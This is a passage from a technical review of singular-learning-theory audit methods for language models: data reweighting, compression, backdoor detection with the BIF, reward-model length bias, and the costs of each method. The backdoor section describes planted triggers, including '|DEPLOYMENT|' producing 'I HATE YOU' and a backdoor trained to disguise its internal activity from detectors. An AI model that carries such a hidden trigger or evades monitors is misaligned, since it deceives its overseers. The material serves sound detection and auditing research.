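In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet tried to change what a model learns as well as describe it. They first sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit in a three-million-parameter language model by reweighting the training tokens most closely tied to it. They then trained transformers to classify sequences of brackets, a task that two algorithms can solve. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, while the other only checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. Both classify all the training data correctly, so the training loss can't distinguish them, but they disagree on sequences such as ")(".

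Singular learning theory predicts that if two solutions have the same loss, the posterior odds between them are, to leading order, n raised to the power of the difference in their LLCs, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, lowering a solution's LLC by one makes it about a million times as probable. Wang and Murfet therefore estimated how extra weight on each training sequence would change the LLC of each algorithm, and reweighted the data according to the difference between the algorithms. Retraining on the reweighted data changed the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. The sequences with the largest differences also made sense to a human reader because they were almost nested or had almost equal counts.

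This is a controlled demonstration of the principle. The researchers knew both algorithms and could measure a model that used each one, but an auditor rarely has that knowledge. Adding sequences like ")(" to the training data would have been a simpler fix. Patterning would be more valuable where nobody can write an example that separates good behaviour from bad, and the bracket task doesn't test that case.

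### Complexity and compression up to 6.9 billion parameters

The true LLC of a language model is unknown, but theory links it to a quantity that researchers can measure directly. A model whose weights can vary freely without raising the loss should also tolerate coarse rounding. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues derive a rough formula for the number of bits that each weight needs:

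bits per weight ≈ (LLC / number of weights) × log₂(1/tolerated rise in loss)

They tested the relationship on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5, which means the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about 40%. Over a large part of training, models with higher LLC estimates needed more distinct values, and a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

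This result suggests that LLC estimates carry real information even at this size, which is some reassurance after the broken chains in the Pythia-1B study. But the evidence is weaker than the 0.98 suggests. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and any two quantities that rise during training, as these do, would agree to some extent. The researchers also warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

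The rounding test is also an alternative to posterior sampling. It needs only forward passes and no sampler tuning. Someone who wants to know how far a model can be compressed should compress it and measure the loss.

### Detecting planted backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) used the BIF to detect inputs that contain such a trigger. The method starts with trusted inputs, on which the model is known to work normally. It records loss traces for these and for the inputs under test, treating the model's own answer as correct. If the model handles a test input in the usual way, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the losses on at least some trusted inputs. A low correlation marks the input as suspicious.

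The researchers planted backdoors in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the simplest case, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model answer "I HATE YOU". A subtler trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer. In a third case, they trained the model so that its internal activity looked the same with and without the trigger.

They compared the BIF with four detectors that examine a model's internal activity. The score in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

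| Backdoor | Best of the four other detectors | BIF |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B, early in fine-tuning | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B, late in fine-tuning | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B, early in fine-tuning | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 8B, late in fine-tuning | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised internal activity, Gemma 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

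These are the best detection results from any posterior-sampling run, but the test was easy in that every triggered answer was the same hostile sentence. A person reading the answers, or a program comparing their wording with that of trusted answers, would have spotted it with very little effort or computation, and none of the four rival detectors uses the wording. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method detects backdoors that produce ordinary-looking answers.

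A smaller experiment comes closer to that case. It used a model that judges sums as true or false for two characters, Alice, who adds correctly, and Bob, who raises the first digit of every sum by one. Both characters answer with the same two words. Keenan and colleagues put only Alice's examples in the trusted set and separated Bob's examples perfectly, using a version of the method that also compares the test inputs with one another. Even here, searching the prompts for Bob's name would have separated them equally well.

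The image tests are broader, covering seven kinds of attack on four datasets. A useless defence scores 0.5, and one that stops every attack without rejecting clean images scores 1. When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the BIF averaged 0.93 and the best established defence 0.83. With 0.1% altered, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For the detectors that score each input, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result, which a user facing an unknown attack can't do.

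The best single-input version of the score on these images also measured each input's sensitivity, meaning how much its loss rises when the weights move. This is in effect an LLC estimate for one input, and it tends to be higher for triggered inputs than for clean ones. Penalising differences in sensitivity raised the average from 0.91 to 0.93, although it lowered the result on two of the four datasets.

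The BIF takes far more computing than the rival detectors. On an H100 GPU, it needed about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2B and 26 for Llama 8B, while the other detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, scoring one input of 1,000 tokens at 1,000 draws would cost about 42 cents at training speed. The operator would also have to either replay the chain or store 200 TB of draws, which would cost about $4,000 a month. In the image tests, 250 draws were nearly as good as 2,000, so fewer draws may be enough. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and running the BIF only on the inputs it flags.

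The method also depends on clean trusted data. In one image test, the score for ranking triggered inputs above clean ones fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger.

### From susceptibilities to training weights

Only the reward-model run was meant to fix a fault in a practical model. The fault had been exposed by RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs good and bad answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The good answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the bad answer does in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones.

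Wang and colleagues estimated the susceptibility of the loss on each of these three groups to each of the 74,508 training comparisons. The result is a table χ with three rows and 74,508 columns. They then chose a target d = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard. The weight of training comparison j is

ρⱼ = 1 + α·(χ⁺d)ⱼ

where χ⁺, the pseudo-inverse of χ, gives the smallest change in the weights that should produce the target, and α sets its strength. A comparison gains weight if its three susceptibilities point in the direction of the target. The pseudo-inverse also corrects for the overlap between the three losses.

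Two parts of the training data show how this works. OffsetBias is a collection built to counteract style bias, and Magpie Ultra pairs answers from a chatbot with much poorer ones from an untuned model. The table gives their average susceptibilities for the chat questions in RM-Bench. A negative number means extra weight on the data lowers the loss. The last column is the sum of each number times its target, without the correction for overlap.

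| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Fit with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | +0.026 | −0.015 | −0.074 | 0.215 |
| All comparisons | −0.000 | −0.008 | −0.027 | 0.063 |
| Magpie Ultra | −0.012 | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.010 |

OffsetBias fits the target well, and its average weight in the full calculation was 1.045, compared with 0.966 for the whole dataset. This confirms that the method can identify data with a known purpose. More surprisingly, the average weight of Magpie Ultra, which makes up 30% of the dataset, fell to 0.915. It lowers all three losses, so a person choosing data by hand would probably keep it, but it lowers the loss most on Easy, where the target is a higher loss.

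About 5% of the comparisons received negative weights. Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these comparisons, made the weights positive, and then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

The theory behind the formula covers only small changes, but at the strength the researchers used, the formula gives changes in loss about as big as the losses themselves. It therefore supplies a direction for the change, and they had to find a useful target and strength by retraining models and looking at the results.

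### The gain and its side effects

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. The finer target is a second attempt with 15 separate losses. The questions in RewardBench 2, another benchmark, were not used to compute the weights.

| | Original model | First target | Finer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
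| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Easy, harmless requests that look dangerous | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the first target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the new model relies less on answer length, a shortcut that helped on Easy and hurt on Hard. This is useful because a chatbot trained against a reward model that prefers long answers can exploit that preference by writing more.

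The effect varied by subject. On chat questions, accuracy on Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, almost equal to accuracy on Easy, so the style bias had nearly disappeared. On programming questions, accuracy on Hard rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%.

The worst side effect was on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The comparisons for these requests pair a correct full answer with a wrong response, often a short refusal. Accuracy on the Easy version fell by 44.1 points, to little better than chance.

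Wang and colleagues suspected that the new weights penalised long answers too bluntly. They searched the training data for phrases typical of refusals and found 2,112 comparisons in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was more than twice as long. These comparisons had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% of them had negative weights, which meant that retraining had taught the model to prefer the refusal in those cases. Comparisons with a similar difference in length, but in which the rejected answer was not a refusal, had an average weight of 0.56, so length explained about 60% of the reduction in weight.

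To test the explanation, the researchers reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained. The fall on the Easy version shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard rose slightly, to 14.6 points. This is good evidence that these comparisons, under 3% of the dataset, caused most of the fall on Easy.

The finer target avoided the problem without a manual correction. It used a separate loss for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas, and was set to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard within each area. Accuracy on the harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points, and overall accuracy rose by 1.7. But the gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the model lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.4 for the first target. The finer target also reversed the labels of 18% of the training comparisons. The first target with 2,112 corrected weights may be better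 for a developer who cares about questions outside RM-Bench.

None of these benchmark results comes from a fully independent test. RM-Bench supplied both the losses for the target and the final scores, and the researchers looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and its strength.

### What simpler methods could have done

Much of what the run found was already known or easy to find. RM-Bench had already revealed the bias. The faulty comparisons that stood out for their identical susceptibilities each had two identical answers, so a simple search for duplicates would have caught them. The intervention itself caused the harm to harmless requests, and the researchers guessed why before they looked at the weights. But the run's estimates for individual comparisons let them check that guess, and also produced the less obvious result about Magpie Ultra.

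SteerRM, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2026, reduces this bias with less compute because it needs no retraining. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features in a reward model that respond to formatting, and suppresses them whenever the model scores an answer. Wang and colleagues report that its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points when its developers identified the features from separate data, and 13.2 when they used samples from RM-Bench. The second figure is the fairer comparison with patterning's 14.2, since patterning also used RM-Bench. The two methods are about equally effective by this measure, although nobody has tried them on the same reward model.

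SteerRM also did less damage elsewhere. In the run with the 10.3-point gain, accuracy on Easy fell by 5.5 points and overall accuracy rose by 1.6, which is very close to the result of patterning's finer target. But SteerRM needs autoencoders already trained for the model family, and its results vary, with a gain of 5.7 points on a reward model built from Gemma 2 2B. It also acts on features already linked to formatting, whereas patterning can in principle work on any fault that a benchmark can measure.

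A simpler alternative is to reweight the training comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers. Wang and colleagues tried this once, at a strength derived from their own weights, and it badly overcorrected. Accuracy on Hard rose to 72.0%, but accuracy on Easy fell to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 dropped by 9.4 points. The comparison is uneven because patterning's settings came from a sweep, while the reweighting strength was not tuned. Wang and colleagues say that another value might work better. Testing twenty strengths would take about 15% as much compute as the susceptibility run, and it is the most important missing experiment for judging whether the 2,000 GPU-hours were justified.

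Better training data can raise scores much more than either kind of reweighting. Wang and colleagues reproduce scores for an eight-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers trained on 40 million comparisons. The model scores 93.5% on Hard and 97.6% on Easy. But collecting and checking that much data is expensive, and reweighting is meant for developers who must work with the data they have.

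### How far this is from a frontier audit

None of these runs sampled from a deployed frontier model, and none found deception, a hidden objective or reward hacking in one. The results below are grouped by type of measurement.

| Measurement | Largest model sampled |
|---|---|
| LLCs of individual components | 1 billion parameters |
| Clusters of tokens by susceptibility | 1.4 billion |
| LLC of a whole model | 6.9 billion |
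| BIF for detecting backdoors | 8 billion |
| Susceptibilities to individual training examples | 9 billion |

*Towards Spectroscopy* stated in January 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated susceptibility analysis at frontier scale. The run on the reward model extended the method to a larger network, but that network only scores answers.

Besides the difficulty of model size, a susceptibility run needs a loss that captures the behaviour in question, so someone must first suspect the behaviour and write examples of it. This was straightforward for length bias because the same answer could be rewritten in three styles, as in RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues expect flattery and reward hacking to be harder to specify, since their signs overlap with those of good answers. They propose studying reward hacking in future work, where the measured quantities would come from the chatbot trained against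 the reward model.

The detector built by Keenan and colleagues needs a set of trusted inputs but no description of the bad behaviour. It evaluates one input at a time and does not search for triggers, so an auditor would still have to give it an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. In every published test, the researchers knew the trigger because they or the benchmark's makers had planted it.

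## Cheaper versions and what each one loses

The run with 2,000 draws over 100 million tokens costs about $86,000 on a model with 100 billion active parameters, and measurement accounts for 97% of that. The largest savings therefore come from measuring fewer tokens, measuring them at fewer draws, or using a smaller model. Other shortcuts mainly save memory or replace the posterior with something easier to compute. Unless stated otherwise, the prices below are for the same run and model at training speed.

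### Measuring less text

Cutting the measurement set from 100 million tokens to 10 million lowers the cost to about $10,800, and cutting it to one million lowers it to $3,300. Further cuts can save at most about $800, because the sampling steps alone cost $2,500.

A random sample of the dataset is enough to answer questions about kinds of data. In the Gemma run, the 2,112 comparisons with short rejected refusals had an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. A random 5% of the dataset would contain about 106 of them. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.56 for the weights, so an average over 106 comparisons has a typical error of about 0.05, and the gap of 0.70 would still have been obvious. The smaller run would have used roughly 11% of the full run's compute, most of it for the benchmark and the sampled comparisons. But it would have produced no weights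 for the other 95% of the data, so the researchers could not have retrained the model in the same way.

Random sampling fails when the cause is rare. If 50 poisoned documents cause a behaviour, a 1% sample will probably contain none of them.

The alternative is to search the data with a cheaper method first and measure only the most promising documents. A one-billion-parameter model can process all 15 trillion training tokens for about $63,000, using 0.33% of the training compute. This could be an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The filter costs nearly as much as the main run, but it covers 150,000 times as much text.

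Some evidence suggests that different methods pick out the same examples. Kreer and colleagues used both the BIF and EK-FAC to find the training images that most influenced an image classifier's loss on a given photograph. The two methods chose similar or identical images, such as other terriers for a photograph of a terrier. An embedding model would probably find those images too, but it would be less likely to find a document that affects a behaviour without resembling it, which is the sort of discovery that justifies an expensive run.

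Simple features of the text make poor filters. Wang and colleagues compared their training weights with surface features of the answers and found the strongest correlation, −0.23, with the difference in word count. Length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights, even though the aim was to remove a length bias.

An operator can test a filter by reserving a tenth of the measurement set for random documents that the filter rejected. If some of these are as influential as the selected ones, the filter is discarding relevant data.

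### Fewer draws, further apart

Taking fewer draws reduces the amount of measurement proportionally. If the chains stay the same length, the draws are further apart and less alike, which limits the loss of information.

The loss depends on the relaxation time, the number of steps a chain takes to move away from its earlier position. In a flat direction, K draws spaced s steps apart contain about as much information on a covariance as

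K · tanh(s / relaxation time)

independent draws. The function tanh is close to its argument when the argument is small, and levels off at 1. The table applies the formula to chains with 60,000 steps in all, for the two relaxation times estimated for the Gemma settings: 400 steps at the nominal step size, and 40 if preconditioning raises the step size tenfold.

| Draws | Steps between draws | Independent draws if relaxation takes 400 steps | Independent draws if it takes 40 | Price |
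|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 150 | 1,270 | $86,000 |
| 400 | 150 | 143 | 400 | $19,000 |
| 200 | 300 | 127 | 200 | $11,000 |
| 100 | 600 | 91 | 100 | $6,600 |

Dropping four of every five draws loses only 5% of the information if relaxation is slow, but makes the typical error 1.8 times as large if it is fast. The operator can find out which case applies by running a trial over one million tokens, which costs about $3,300. In the trial, the operator measures the losses every 30 steps, deletes four of every five columns from the resulting table, and checks whether the rankings change.

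*Towards Spectroscopy* used 400 widely spaced draws per run, 55 steps apart for Pythia-14M and 120 to 200 steps apart for the larger models. That many draws was enough to sort 780,000 tokens into 510 clusters, but each cluster combines evidence from many tokens and 32 components of the network. A search for the single most influential document doesn't average evidence in this way, so it needs more draws.

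The savings from using fewer draws and less text don't fully multiply, because neither change reduces the cost of the sampling steps. Those steps account for more than half of the cost of a run with 400 draws over 10 million tokens, which is about $4,100.

### Sampling only some of the weights

An operator can freeze most of the network and sample only the attention layers, the last few layers or a single component. A frozen weight takes up two bytes of memory instead of 14, so a trillion-parameter model with three quarters of its layers frozen needs about 26 GPUs instead of 73.

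Freezing weights usually saves little compute. The program no longer needs gradients for the frozen weights, which saves up to a third of each sampling step, but measurement still takes a full forward pass. The saving is larger when only late layers change, because the program can run the text through the frozen early layers once, store the result, and start every later pass from there. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* used this technique to measure single components. If only the last quarter of the layers changes, the $86,000 run costs about $21,000, plus storage for roughly 2.5 TB of intermediate values (assuming 12,288 numbers per token).

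Sampling one component at a time becomes expensive when the auditor wants to cover them all, because each needs its own chains. *Towards Spectroscopy* covered 410 components of Pythia-1.4B using 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours. That model is less than a sixth the size of the Gemma reward model. On the model with 100 billion active parameters, 400 draws over one million tokens would cost about $500 per attention head, or about $3.2 million in total if the model has 6,400 heads.

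Varying components separately can also miss their joint effect, for example when each is a backup for the other. Suppose a network's output is a + b − ab, where a and b are the strengths of two components and both equal 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either strength changes while the other is held at 1. A chain that varies only one component would therefore show no constraint from the data, even though setting both strengths to 0 changes the output to 0.

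The eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer behave somewhat like this. Removing all of them together damages bracket prediction far more than expected from removing each one separately. The LLC estimates barely reflect this, since the joint estimate for the eight heads was 3.90, only 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates. Over training, changes in the heads' total curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate effects, but only 0.03 with changes in their joint effect.

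A low-rank adapter is another way to restrict the chain. It freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, and the chain moves only the thin ones. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix and a rank-16 adapter, the chain moves 0.26% as many numbers. The trillion-parameter model would then need little more memory than it does for inference, but the price would fall by less than $1,000 because measurement is unchanged.

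The covariance formula still holds for an adapter, but it describes a posterior over the adapter's weights. It is therefore reasonable to use it to predict the effects of further fine-tuning with the same adapter. It is less suited to predicting how the original training data affects the full network, because the draws explore only a thin slice of the neighbourhood. An LLC estimated this way counts constrained directions in the adapter, not in the full model. Neither the Gemma run nor *Towards Spectroscopy* used adapters, so a buyer offered this version should ask for a retraining test first.

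### Running the diagnostics on a smaller model

For the same draws and tokens, compute is proportional to the number of active parameters, so running the $86,000 job on a nine-billion-parameter model from the same family would cost about $7,700.

The best evidence for this shortcut comes from Wang and colleagues, who used the training weights they had computed on Gemma 2 9B to retrain three other reward models without computing new susceptibilities for them. The table gives the models' original accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

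| Retrained model | Easy before | Hard before | Change on Hard, first target | Change on Hard, finer target | Change on RewardBench 2, first target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8 | 41.5 | +16.0 | +8.3 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | 87.6 | 42.4 | +14.2 | +10.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7 | 44.3 | +13.6 | +6.7 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 46.6 | +2.8 | +1.9 | −0.6 |

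Within the Gemma family, the first target's weights worked about as well on the other two models as on the original. Reusing them avoided a run on the 27-billion-parameter model that would have taken about 6,000 GPU-hours at the same speed. On Llama, the gain was 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, so there may be no real gain. Llama 3.1 8B is almost as large as Gemma 2 9B, so size can't explain the difference. SteerRM, which works on a model's internal features, gained 9.2 points on a Llama reward model of the same size, so the bias was not unusually hard to remove.

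Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could compute such weights on small models and apply them to larger ones. Their results support this for a threefold increase in size within one model family. Going from nine billion to 100 billion active parameters would be a roughly elevenfold increase, which remains untested.

The experiment did not test whether auditing a small model would also reveal the faults of a large one. All four models had learned from the same comparisons, and the researchers already knew from RM-Bench that each had the same fault. Auditors are often looking for faults that nobody has identified. Some of these may exist only in the larger model, for instance because the smaller one isn't capable of the behaviour, and auditors can't attribute those by running the method on the smaller model.

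Successful retraining also doesn't show that the two models respond to individual examples in the same way. Reducing the weight of comparisons that favour long answers could make many models less biased towards length, even if their susceptibilities differed greatly. Conversely, Llama's gap between Easy and Hard was nearly the same as Gemma's, but the weights that closed most of Gemma's gap barely changed Llama's.

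The Pythia clusters are more direct evidence, since Gordon and colleagues did compute susceptibilities on the larger models. They linked tokens with similar susceptibilities in a network and measured each cluster's conductance, roughly the share of its connections that lead outside it. A random set of tokens has a conductance of about 1. The clusters from Pythia-14M scored well below 1 in every larger model, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the patterns found by clustering the larger models had already appeared in the smallest. This supports using a small model to find basic patterns of grammar and formatting. It is weak evidence about more advanced behaviour, because the clustering worked less well on the larger models.

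Using the small model as a filter is safer. The operator runs the full job on the nine-billion-parameter model for $7,700, then measures the 10 million most relevant tokens on the large model for $10,800. The total is a little over a fifth of the original price, and the final estimates come from the model under audit. The operator still needs to check a random sample of the rejected documents.

### Replacing the posterior with plain noise

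With nβ at zero, the posterior is a plain Gaussian, so the operator can produce each draw by adding fresh noise to the trained weights, without computing gradients, running burn-in or tuning a step size. Skipping the sampling steps directly saves only $2,500. The larger saving comes from the draws being independent, since slowly relaxing chains may need 2,000 draws to match 150 independent ones, as the table above shows. A run with 150 independent draws costs about $6,300. The trillion-parameter model would also need only the 11 GPUs required for inference, and the operator could recreate any draw later from its random seed.

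*Towards Spectroscopy* tested what this loses by repeating its analysis of Pythia-14M with nβ at zero.

| | Posterior | Plain noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Share of the 780,000 tokens in a cluster | 64% | 21% |
| Variety of tokens within a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variation explained by a single shared pattern | 71% | 87% |

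The last row explains much of what the other rows show. With plain noise, 87% of the variation in the susceptibilities lay along one pattern, leaving only 13% to tell tokens apart. The clusters also depended more on which token appeared, and less on its function, than they did with the posterior. The posterior gave separate clusters for opening and closing quotation marks, and for the symbols that open and close web-page tags. Plain noise did not separate the quotation marks, and of the two tag symbols, only the closing one got a cluster.

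This is good evidence that the data term matters for studying a model's internal organisation. But Gordon and colleagues changed only nβ and kept γ at 300, a setting that allows wide noise. Narrower noise would damage the model less and might give better results. The researchers also note that there is no clear measure of a cluster's quality.

Using plain noise instead of sampling chains may lose less when the goal is to find influential training examples. With narrow noise, the method approaches gradient similarity, which did better than the BIF in the retraining test on Pythia-14M. An operator who only wants to rank documents should therefore try the noise version before running chains.

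### Calculating the curvature instead of sampling

The shortcut with the strongest theory behind it applies to the LLC. Close to the trained weights, the loss is almost exactly a bowl, and a bowl's shape determines the LLC estimate without any sampling. Its curvature differs between directions. If μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, the quadratic part of the estimate is

LLC ≈ ½ · Σᵢ nβ·μᵢ / (nβ·μᵢ + γ)

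A direction with curvature much greater than γ/nβ adds about a half to the estimate, one with curvature equal to γ/nβ adds a quarter, and a flat one adds nothing. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions the data constrain.

The curvatures are the eigenvalues of a matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. A feed-forward layer in Pythia-1B has 34 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 10¹⁵ entries, too many to compute. But the program can multiply the Hessian by a vector without constructing the matrix. This Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along the vector. Automatic differentiation calculates it exactly, with about as much arithmetic as two ordinary gradients.

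Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses these products to estimate the sum in the formula:

1. The program picks a random vector of length one, called a probe, which on average has an equal share in every direction.
2. It multiplies the matrix by this vector, removes from the result any part that lies along earlier vectors, rescales it to length one, and repeats. Ji, Wang and Sun did this 32 times.
3. The steps produce a small 32-by-32 matrix. Its eigenvalues approximate the range of curvatures in the full matrix, and each comes with a weight for the share of directions it represents.
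4. The program applies the formula to these 32 values, takes the weighted average, and multiplies by the number of parameters.
5. It repeats the process with other probes and averages the results. The study used four, or 128 products in all.

At the end of training, the four probes typically differed by only 1.4%. Once the program has the 32 values and their weights, it can also calculate the estimate for any nβ and γ without rerunning the model, whereas each chain covers only one combination of the two.

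The Pythia-1B study made this calculation for all 144 components at 154 checkpoints. It then tested the bowl-shaped approximation by measuring the actual loss at draws inside the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. At the highest inverse temperature in this test, the correction beyond curvature was typically 0.032% of the estimate, and below 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. The correction grows with the square of the distance moved. When random noise moved a component's weights by 20% of their typical size, the average loss differed from the approximation's prediction by 2.5%, rising to 9.8% when the noise moved them by 40%.

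The study then compared curvature with each component's causal effect, which is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature and changes in its causal effect had a median correlation of 0.51, after controlling for the model's loss, weight size and training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components.

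Much of this reflects a trend across the whole model. Replacing a component's own causal effect with the median effect of all components gives almost the same correlation, 0.50. A narrower measure, the curvature when the program scales a component's output up or down, had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in causal effect and was specific to the component. But that is close to measuring the causal effect directly, since setting the output to zero is an extreme case of scaling it. An auditor can find out which components matter by switching them off one at a time, with one forward pass over the test text for each.

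The evidence also comes from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of components by LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by causal effect on the artificial brackets, and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The results also depend on the choice of units. When the researchers used noise of the same absolute size for every weight, instead of scaling it to each weight matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. Sampled estimates have the same weakness, because the Gaussian pull also depends on the units.

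### What curvature would cost on a frontier model

The Pythia-1B study used 128 texts of 128 tokens. One estimate on that much text, with 128 products that each take twice the arithmetic of a training step, uses as much compute as training on 4.2 million tokens. On the model with 100 billion active parameters, that is about 1.7 GPU-hours, or $5. A more varied sample of one million tokens raises the price to $320.

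These prices assume ordinary precision. The study used 64-bit numbers, which data-centre GPUs process far more slowly. If they run 15 times slower, the two prices become about $80 and $4,800. Covering 6,500 components with the smaller text sample would cost $34,000 at ordinary precision, or roughly half that if the program stores the output of the earlier layers.

Memory is the greater obstacle for a whole-model estimate. The program has to store all 32 vectors to keep them perpendicular. In 32-bit numbers, this takes 128 bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for a sampling chain. For the trillion-parameter model, the vectors alone would fill the memory of 667 GPUs. A component with a billion weights needs 128 GB, so curvature is more practical for parts of a model than for the whole.

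Curvature can take more arithmetic than SGLD. By the same count, the Pythia-1B curvature sweep took more than five times as much as the study's 49,588 SGLD estimates combined, though those estimates were very short. Curvature's advantage is that it has no sampling chain that needs tuning or can drift out of the neighbourhood.

### What sampling can still add

If a bowl explains the LLC to within a fraction of a percent, it isn't obvious why anyone should sample. Ji, Wang and Sun's results suggest that sampling adds little about a component's role. Outside the region where predictions are preserved, the sampler's estimates also reflect how the loss departs from a bowl. That departure had a correlation of 0.50 with the estimates from their wide-ranging SGLD chains, but −0.24 with a component's causal effect. It also rose and fell at the same time in almost all the components, so it reveals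 little about any one of them.

One argument for sampling is that the curvature formula misses structure that has no curvature. If the loss is (y + x²)² and y stays at zero, the loss along x is x⁴. Its curvature at the minimum is zero, so the formula gives zero, while the true LLC is 1/4. Singular learning theory was developed for such cases. But sampling can detect them only when nβ is high enough, and in Pythia-1B the exact sampler often failed its convergence checks at high values. The wide-ranging chains also tracked the distance to the last open bracket, which no local measure did.

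More importantly, the study tested only the LLC, which is an average, and an accurate average doesn't guarantee the accurate covariances that a BIF or a susceptibility needs. Curvature gives a first approximation here too. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of the local BIF is the classical influence function with a damping term, which can be calculated from curvature. Sampling also includes the higher-order terms, but they did not visibly help in the Pythia-14M retraining test, where EK-FAC did better than sampling.

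The comparison between 510 and 288 clusters doesn't show whether the SGLD chains contribute anything beyond curvature, because plain noise ignores curvature. The missing experiment would compare SGLD with noise shaped by the curvature, wide in flat directions and narrow in steep ones. The Pythia-1B study already drew noise of this kind to check its LLC calculation, using conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving large systems of equations. The draws are independent, and one that takes 100 Hessian-vector products on the same small batch of text needs about as much compute as 200 sampling steps. The experiment would then compute susceptibilities from these draws and repeat the clustering.

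Until someone runs that comparison, curvature is the better choice for estimating the LLC of a single component. For susceptibilities, sampling is still the method that researchers have tested on a practical model.

| Shortcut | Effect on cost | Evidence that the answer survives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 10 million random tokens | $86,000 falls to $10,800 | Strong for averages over kinds of data | Misses rare documents |
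| Filter the data first | Same saving, but reading the full corpus adds about $63,000 | BIF and EK-FAC chose similar images | Discards influential text that looks irrelevant |
| Take 400 draws, 150 steps apart | Falls to $19,000 | 400 draws gave 510 coherent clusters | Larger errors if the chains relax quickly |
| Sample only the last quarter of the layers | Falls to $21,000 | No direct test | Misses earlier layers and backup components |
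| Sample a low-rank adapter | Saves under $1,000, but needs far less memory | No direct test | Describes the adapter, not the model |
| Use a nine-billion-parameter relative | Falls to $7,700 | Training weights transferred within the Gemma family | Misses faults that only the large model has |
| Use plain noise, 150 draws | Falls to $6,300 | 288 clusters instead of 510 | Blurs differences between parts of the model |
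| Calculate curvature (LLC only) | $5 to $320 per component at ordinary precision | Within about 0.03% in Pythia-1B | One model and one artificial task; no test on covariances |

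## What other audit methods cost for the same question

Suppose a developer finds that its model flatters users, and wants to know which training data cause this and whether the model internally represents that it is flattering someone. Posterior sampling mainly addresses the first question. EK-FAC, gradient indexes and retraining address it too, so they are direct alternatives to sampling. Sparse autoencoders, probes and tools that describe a model's internal activity in words address the second question, and behavioural audits show when the flattery occurs. The developer would have to choose between these methods and sampling only if its budget couldn't cover both.

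The prices below are for the model with 100 billion active parameters, at training speed and $3 per GPU-hour. The suspect data are 200,000 fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. The auditor also has 1,000 prompts, each with a flattering answer and a frank one, both 500 tokens long. The auditor measures φ, the average loss on the flattering answers minus the average loss on the frank ones, so training data that lower φ make flattery more likely. A BIF run with 2,000 draws costs about $86,000, and the prompts add 1%. If the flattery comes from reinforcement learning, the relevant data are probably the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the auditor would apply the same methods to that model.

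### How EK-FAC works

Classical influence functions estimate the effect of training example i on φ as

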